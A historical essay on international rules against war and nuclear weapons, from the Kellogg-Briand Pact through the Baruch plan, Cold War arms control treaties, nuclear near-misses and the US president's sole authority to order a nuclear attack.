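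The Kellogg-Briand Pact was widely dismissed as naive until Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, defended it in *The Internationalists* (2017). Before 1928, they argue, international law made a conqueror the legal owner of the territory he took, whether or not his cause was just. Once war was illegal, an aggressor could still occupy a province but could not legally own it. After Japan took Manchuria, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any change made by breaking the pact, and the League took the same position. A conqueror whose ownership nobody recognised found it harder to sell the province's resources or even to exchange mail with other countries.

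Hathaway and Shapiro supported this with a list of more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014. They present their results in *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (Gulf News) and debate them with three critics, Jackson, Gorman and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XXI-15*.

| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Land conquered per year (sq km) | 295,486 | 14,950 |
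| A state's yearly risk of conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The number of conquests fell by nearly four-fifths, and the amount of land taken fell by about 95 per cent. A state could previously expect to lose territory about once every 75 years, and afterwards about once every 590 years.

The timing is the weak point in Hathaway and Shapiro's argument. By their own account, the number and size of conquests fell only slightly between 1929 and 1948. They answer that states had stopped accepting these conquests as lawful and that the Allies reversed almost all of them, going back to 1928. The Soviet Union was the main exception and kept large gains. But the Allies also took Taiwan and Korea from Japan, which had acquired them in 1895 and 1910, so 1928 was not a clean dividing line. The Allies could reverse the conquests of Germany, Italy and Japan because they had defeated those countries.

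Other critics accept that conquest declined but doubt that the pact caused it. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the First World War turned opinion in developed countries against war, and that the world would have turned out much the same without the pact. He blames the war of 1939 largely on Hitler. The historian Daniel Gorman thinks the legal change needed the Second World War to take hold. The historian Stephen Wertheim points out that the pact banned war in general, so judging it by conquest alone is an easier test. He also thinks the American officials who planned the United Nations drew more on the League and wartime alliances than on the pact.

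Hathaway and Shapiro agree that the pact only began the change and could not have worked alone. They argue that it still mattered because Stimson gave it as his reason for refusing to recognise Japan's gains. They also grant that nuclear weapons and trade helped reduce conquest after 1945.

Another problem is that their data include only successful seizures, as a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva noted. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, counted failed attempts as well. He found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but that attempts to take small pieces of territory remained far more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small, thinly populated, ungarrisoned place and hoped that nobody would fight for it. Altman concludes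 that governments have been avoiding war rather than respecting borders, and calls the change in conquest "a symptom of war's decline, not its cause".

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions whether conquest was simply normal in the nineteenth century. Still, large conquests clearly became rarer. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, calculates that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared about every three years.

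The figures cannot show how much of this was due to the pact, because the sharp drop came after 1945, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, nuclear weapons were new, and the aggressors of the 1930s were under occupation. The pact's clearest effects were legal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on it to try German leaders for starting the war, and in 1945 the United Nations Charter again banned the use of force. The Charter gave a Security Council the power to enforce the ban, and gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China a veto over the Council's decisions.

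## Nuclear weapons and arms control, 1945–1991

Fifty governments signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, and three weeks later American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Hardly any of the Charter's authors had known about the bomb. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. The fire-bombing of Tokyo had killed about as many people as either bomb, but it took some 300 aircraft rather than the one that bombed Hiroshima.

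A few people began thinking about rules before the weapon existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the first proposals to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race unless they opened talks with the Soviet Union early. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt at their meeting, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up a month later.

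### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose there. Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants: David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and executives from three large firms. They took about seven weeks.

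Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors would not work. Making reactor fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what each factory's owners intended. One uranium plant of the kind the Americans had built might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people running it, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Few good scientists would want careers as police, and the people they questioned would resent them. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating and have a reason to cheat first.

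The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and every plant that made bomb material. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it knew at least as much as any country that cheated. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations under licence, and make radioactive materials for medicine and industry. Inspection would be much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

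Under the plan, the United States would give up its advantage in stages. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, and the United States could keep making bombs until a later date that the plan did not set. Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets disclosed in the early talks might save a well-equipped rival one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have the plants on its soil.

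Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that made it useless for bombs and was hard to remove. Other scientists criticised this idea at the time, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it has never worked. The consultants also thought nobody would be able to fuse light atoms on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb six years later. This mistake mattered less because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so an Authority that controlled uranium could have prevented both.

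### The Baruch plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. He presented his version to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed fourteen measures to give an international Authority general control of atomic energy, with as little interference as possible in existing businesses. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them "under its dominion", run as well as inspect the plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have a monopoly of research on atomic explosives. It would spread plants and stockpiles around the world. Nations could do safer work under licence, and the Authority could revise the line between safe and dangerous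 as science advanced. Its staff, recruited internationally and on merit, would have free entry to every country for inspections. Control would arrive in stages, the United States would release information as each stage required, and national atomic agencies would answer to the Authority where necessary.

Baruch's main addition was that countries would agree on penalties for having or using a bomb illegally, making or holding bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running dangerous projects without a licence. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and punishments were working.

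Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then discuss how to check on one another.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons |
| Mines and refineries | Authority owns and runs them | Private firms could run them under the Authority | Stay in national hands |
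| Existing American bombs | Left vague | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Agreed penalties, no veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

### Why the talks failed

The two sides argued for six months without changing their positions. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

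The order of the steps was an obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium deposits and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The order Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

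The dispute over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war even if it cast a veto. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he found it hard to compromise.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement enough to take a risk for it. Many American officials saw the bomb as a cheap way to defend Europe after the army went home, and they expected to have a monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to build a bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policy without outside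 interference.

Soviet archives show a little more flexibility than this suggests. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientist on the Soviet delegation warned in October 1946 that the country seemed to oppose any inspection. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he had a veto, but he was probably trying to win the argument in public. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

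Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think a different result would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and that a single case cannot settle whether international control is possible.

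### From seven bombs to sixty thousand

Secrecy was so strict that American planners and negotiators did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners assumed that there were 196, when there were about seven.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. The first one it tested, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

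According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling about every sixteen months. By comparison, Ian Morris's scores for Western war-making capacity as a whole doubled about every eighteen years in the twentieth century. From the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union also had missiles that could cross the world in half an hour.

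The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, partly because the armed forces retired many short-range and air-defence weapons. The Soviet stockpile overtook it in the late 1970s and peaked at around 40,000 in 1986, when the world total was between 60,000 and 70,000. By the end of 1991 the world total had fallen to roughly 50,000.

### Why arms control is so rare

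In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals have arms races when they could agree on the balance of power that arming would produce and save the money. They think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state can show that it is keeping its word by allowing inspections.

Their explanation is that monitoring reveals too much. Inspectors who check that a military base has no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without teaching the inspecting side so much that it would rather attack, or arm, than keep the agreement. If spies and satellites can catch enough cheating on their own, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, they need inspections that meet both conditions, and sometimes none do.

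An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Country A and country B share something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same payoff this year, so a lasting peace is worth 10 in total. An arms race would leave A with 5 and B with 2, wasting 3. If B secretly developed a new weapon, B's position would be worth 8. B gives up 0.18 for each year it tries, and each year it has a 30 per cent chance of success.

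B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 2) − 0.18, or 1.44. But B risks losing its reward for complying, which can be worth up to the 3 that peace saves. B loses the reward if the weapon works, because A will then know about it, or if the attempt fails but A notices. If A's satellites detect 20 per cent of failed attempts, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) × 3, or about 1.19. That is less than 1.44, so B would cheat, and A won't make the deal. A would need to detect at least a third of failed attempts to deter B.

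A therefore asks for inspections, but what the inspectors learn would also help A in a fight. A could now have a year of peace and then fight, which is worth 1 plus nine-tenths of what it would win. B could expel the inspectors and arm, which is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) − 0.18, or 3.24. The deal must be worth at least as much to each side as its alternative, and there is only 10 to share.

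| How A checks | Chance of catching B in a year | Value of fighting to A | Least the two would accept in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 5 | | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 6 | 9.64 | Deal |
| Intrusive inspections | 90% | 7 | 10.54 | No deal, because A would be tempted to fight |

The table assumes that whatever A gains in a fight, B loses. Surprisingly, in the model a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else useful, however tempting it was to cheat.

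The theory also implies that a complete ban is harder to check than a limit, because a few hidden bombs matter a great deal if everyone else has none but very little if everyone has thousands. This may partly explain why the superpowers could not agree in 1946, when there were almost no bombs, but could in 1972, when there were tens of thousands.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, and France would not accept general limits without inspections. Foreign spies could count battleships, so governments were able to limit those. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited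 weapons that each could monitor from outside.

The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that fear of inspection came up in all three sets of negotiations. It is harder to show that the negotiations would have succeeded without that fear, so it did not necessarily cause all of the spending. Stalin, for example, disliked foreign inspectors but also wanted a bomb, and might have rejected an agreement even if inspection had not worried him.

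### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war over the next thirteen days. Their leaders had no quick way to talk. One letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President John Kennedy, and Khrushchev announced the final settlement over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line for typed messages between Washington and Moscow, an agreement that needed no verification. They used the line in 1967 during the war between Israel and its neighbours.

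The efforts that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 began in the 1950s. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world worried about radioactive material in milk. Both superpowers said they wanted to ban all tests. Instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

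The Cuban crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree on a test ban, and they reached one by leaving out underground tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The treaty had no inspectors, because each side could detect such explosions from a distance. The United States had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 from radioactive dust collected by its aircraft.

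The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first important rule on nuclear weapons, eighteen years after the first bomb. It worked well against fallout, although France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. It hardly slowed the arms race, because both superpowers went on to test more bombs underground than they had tested above ground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

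In March 1963 Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Other forecasts put the number at 25 or 30. China's test in 1964 made such forecasts look plausible. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The five that had tested before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, would check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries with the bomb did not have to accept inspections, so the treaty mostly spared them the exposure that Coe and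 Vaynman describe.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviets, by contrast, had seen the Baruch plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly.

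Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the original five, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty does not fully explain why the total is so far below the 25 or 30 once forecast. The forecasts mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, and many of those never much wanted one. Trager emphasises security guarantees, which reassured countries without their own weapons. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes.

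The treaty also had weaknesses. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India made its first bomb, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Trager notes that some critics think sharing civilian technology has produced more nuclear states, not fewer. Iraq was a member but was able to hide much of its programme until its defeat in 1991, because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. Still, most members have kept their promise even though some had good reasons to break it, which is an unusually good record for a rule on such a powerful weapon.

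### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing long-range forces under inspection, and the Soviet Union refused. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both countries were starting to build missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Strategists worried that a country with good defences might think it could attack and survive the retaliation, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. By then satellites could photograph and count missile silos, which removed much of the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use these two cases to show that a deal became possible when outside monitoring improved.

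In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two countries reduced the limit to one site in 1974. The second agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and more than 2,300 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower figure partly because it had more bombers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them, and a joint commission handled complaints.

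The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both learning to put several warheads on one missile. Together they added thousands of warheads over the next decade. Navies had done much the same after the Washington treaty of 1922, when they stopped building battleships and competed in cruisers.

Scholars disagree about what the negotiators wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and military advantage, and argues that Nixon's government pursued all three in negotiating the missile defence treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for a stable balance cannot explain the talks, and that the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance. These accounts suggest that the treaties were less about restraint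 for its own sake, but governments seldom sign arms treaties for purely selfless reasons. It also helped that only two governments had to agree. Scharre and Lamberth note that arms control is easier when a few states hold most of the military power.

A second agreement followed in 1979. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the agreement, but both sides broadly kept to its limits for several years.

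### The INF Treaty and START, 1987–1991

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the American-led alliance, began deploying American missiles in Europe in response in 1983. The first talks on these weapons broke down that year. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting to cut military spending, and he was much less worried about foreign inspectors than his predecessors had been.

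In December 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country for years. The superpowers had never before accepted such intrusive inspections.

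Coe and Vaynman treat the two rounds of talks as a test of the theory, since the weapons were the same in both but the fear of inspection had eased by the second. American behaviour also provides some evidence for it. Washington had demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, but it reduced this demand when the Soviets seemed ready to accept and American defence companies and intelligence agencies realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access.

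Gorbachev and President George Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 long-range warheads, under counting rules that understated the bombs on aircraft. The two sides exchanged detailed data and signals from missile test flights, and allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

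No Cold War treaty limited a country's total number of warheads. The American stockpile began falling in 1967 for other reasons, and the world total began falling before START was signed. In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through public announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. Arms control agreements made the competition more predictable and cut some dangerous weapons, but the largest reductions depended on the end of the Cold War.

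### Accidents and false alarms

In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps needed for it to explode. A government engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The switch was there to prevent accidental explosions, so the safety design worked, but only barely.

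On 27 October 1962, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later said that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other veterans doubted that the captain came so close to using it. The same day, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate.

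In November 1979 training data simulating a massive Soviet missile attack got into the live system, and screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed the attack as real. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

In September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet leaders would presumably have waited for radar confirmation, but they would have had only a few minutes to decide.

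In response, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of accidents that might look like an attack. The United States also developed electronic locks for its warheads and, Trager reports, shared the technology with the Soviet Union. But treaties played no part in containing the incidents. A safety switch kept the Goldsboro bomb from detonating, and people's judgement kept the other incidents from getting worse.

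### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Deterrence is the most common explanation for why no state used nuclear weapons in war after 1945. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither could gain from starting a nuclear war. This fits the behaviour of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fear of reprisal had similarly restrained armies from using gas in the Second World War. Deterrence explains less well why states did not use nuclear weapons against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although each failed to win. Israel's nuclear weapons also did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking it in 1973.

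The wars against weaker opponents are the best evidence for a taboo, a widespread feeling that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military case. In March 1953, while they were considering using the bomb in Korea, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would not have needed to say so unless they felt restrained by it. But the United States also had other reasons not to use the bomb in Korea, since it had few good targets, its allies objected and the Soviet Union had the bomb by then. No nuclear state has faced conquest, so it is also hard to tell how far a taboo would hold in that case.

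Treaties and other institutions probably mattered less directly. Nobody can point to a crisis in which a treaty stopped a leader who wanted to use the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the number of governments that could use it, and the hotline and satellite monitoring gave leaders better information about each other. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, but also credits American survival to other diplomatic and military decisions and "a good deal of luck".

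Luck explains more about why accidents and mistakes did not lead to war than about why leaders chose not to attack. Safeguards were weak enough that a slightly different fault at Goldsboro, or a different officer on duty at the Soviet warning centre in 1983, might have led to disaster. Deterrence offers little protection against such errors, because a government that believes missiles are already on the way may think it has nothing left to lose by firing. The role of luck is hard to estimate, because years without a nuclear war are consistent with either a tiny yearly risk or a worrying one.

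## Who may order a nuclear attack, 1945–2026

Since 1945, US presidents have been able to start a nuclear war without anyone's agreement, although only Congress can declare war and no clause of the Constitution or statute explicitly gives presidents this power. Eisenhower discussed using the bomb in Korea with his National Security Council, and Kennedy spent much of the Cuban missile crisis with a group of advisers, but neither needed their approval to order a nuclear attack.

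### How the president came to decide alone

Truman hardly exercised this power in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb), the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved the strike order, and Truman let the existing plans go ahead. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, General Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

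The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not specify who could order the use of the bomb. It gave custody of the weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which would transfer them to the armed forces only on the president's order. Civilian custody also controlled the weapons' use, because the armed forces could not use them without first receiving them. The armed forces repeatedly asked for the weapons, and Truman mostly refused. Starting in 1951, he let them have complete bombs, but no more than nine.

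In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a clear ruling on who could authorise an atomic attack, and mentioned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so on their own initiative. The National Security Council replied that September with a paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". NSC-30 gave Congress no part in the decision. It also advised against deciding in advance whether to use the bomb, or debating the question in public, because the Soviets might begin to doubt American resolve.

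In 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb, but no such statute existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes the power largely to policy tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, an argument officials began to make only later.

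The president's sole authority therefore began as a form of civilian control over the military. Truman feared that officers would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, so he kept the decision to himself. Most of the physical separation disappeared under Eisenhower, when new designs sealed the nuclear core inside the weapon and the armed forces wanted weapons ready at short notice. By January 1961 the military held about 90 per cent of more than 18,000 weapons. Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use them in certain emergencies.

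### From warning to launch

A missile from a Russian silo would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. The timings below are for an attack from silos, and they are rough because the real procedures are secret.

| Minutes after launch | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 2–8 | Officers judge whether the attack is real and alert the president |
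| 8–15 | The president talks to commanders and advisers and looks at a list of attack options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase |
| 15–20 | The president chooses, proves his identity with a code from a card, and the Pentagon sends a short coded order |
| 20–25 | Crews in underground launch centres check the order and fire |
| About 30 | The first enemy warheads land |

The president has some six to twelve minutes to decide how to respond to incoming missiles, and less if they come from a submarine. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that nobody could apply reason in six minutes. The president can ask for advice but does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must relay the order. An officer may refuse an illegal order, though staff lawyers have normally already reviewed the prepared options.

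The deadline applies only if missiles are already on the way. A president considering a first strike could take weeks to decide, but the same procedure would carry out the order just as quickly and with no more checks.

### Locks and two-person rules

In 1960 members of Congress who toured bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, stop a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew receives only when the order arrives. The armed forces resisted, worried that a lock might fail in a war, and the locks spread slowly. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said that the Air Force had set the code for its long-range missiles to eight zeros to avoid delay. The Air Force has denied this.

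The United States also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre normally has to do the same.

Locks and two-person rules guard against a thief, a mutinous officer or a mistake at a base. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* observes, past reforms dealt with unauthorised launches, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Nothing in the launch system stops a president from ordering one. If anything, the locks strengthened the president's sole authority, because they made it physically difficult for most commanders to fire without the president.

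### Britain, France and Russia

In Britain the prime minister has the power to order a nuclear attack. Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters to the captains of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The submarines can fire without a code from shore, but as a safeguard several of the crew must act together. In France a decree of 1964 gave the power to the president. In the Soviet Union the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held it. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have communication briefcases, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs the other two to order an attack.

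Parliament has no vote on a launch in any of these countries. Their constitutions differ so much that the nature of the weapon probably explains this concentration of authority better than any particular legal system does. The need for speed cannot fully explain the American case, however, because NSC-30 dates from 1948, when the Soviet Union had no bomb and an American attack would have taken many hours by aircraft. Missiles arrived about a decade later and made the arrangement much harder to change.

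### Whether the bomb took the war power from legislatures

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb changed the whole presidency. The wartime project ran on money that most of Congress knew nothing about, and Wills thought it became the model for later secret programmes. He also argued that a president who might have to order a nuclear attack at any moment is always on a war footing and can claim wartime powers in peacetime.

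Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that before a country could fight, its legislature once had to vote for war and large numbers of citizens had to be willing to serve. Soldiers could desert or refuse to fight, as many did in Russia in 1917. Nuclear weapons let a leader kill millions with the help of a few crews, so neither kind of consent is necessary. She concluded that such weapons are incompatible with the U.S. Constitution and that the United States has to dismantle them.

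One reply is that deterrence needs speed. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* traces the existing procedure to the fear of a sudden Soviet attack, and an enemy who expected Congress to debate for a week might hope to destroy the missiles first. Another reply is that legislatures accepted the change, since Congress has funded the arsenal every year and has never passed a law restricting its use. Ruhl (2026) argues instead, in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, that this inaction helped presidents usurp the power to declare war. Acceptance settles the matter only if a legislature can give up such a power by doing nothing.

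Consent was also a weaker restraint than Scarry suggests. In 1914 legislatures voted for war almost unanimously and millions of men went. Presidents also took over the decision to enter conventional wars, which nobody has to make within minutes. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress. Wills would attribute this habit to the bomb, but the large permanent army that Hamilton warned about is at least as good an explanation.

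### The War Powers Resolution

After Korea and Vietnam, Congress tried to regain influence over conventional war by passing the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over President Nixon's veto. As the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains, a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves the operation, with up to 30 more days if he certifies that a safe withdrawal requires it. Congress could also order a withdrawal at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

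Every president since 1973 has called the War Powers Resolution an unconstitutional limit on the commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 168 presidential reports to Congress under the law from 1975 to March 2017. Only one cited the provision that starts the 60-day clock, and that operation, the recapture of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia, was over by the time President Ford reported it. The law also lets Congress order forces withdrawn by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court put that power in serious doubt when it decided in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot take legally binding action without sending it to the president. Congress then created a faster procedure for joint resolutions, but the president can veto those, and an override needs two-thirds of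 each chamber. Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 and one on Iran in 2020.

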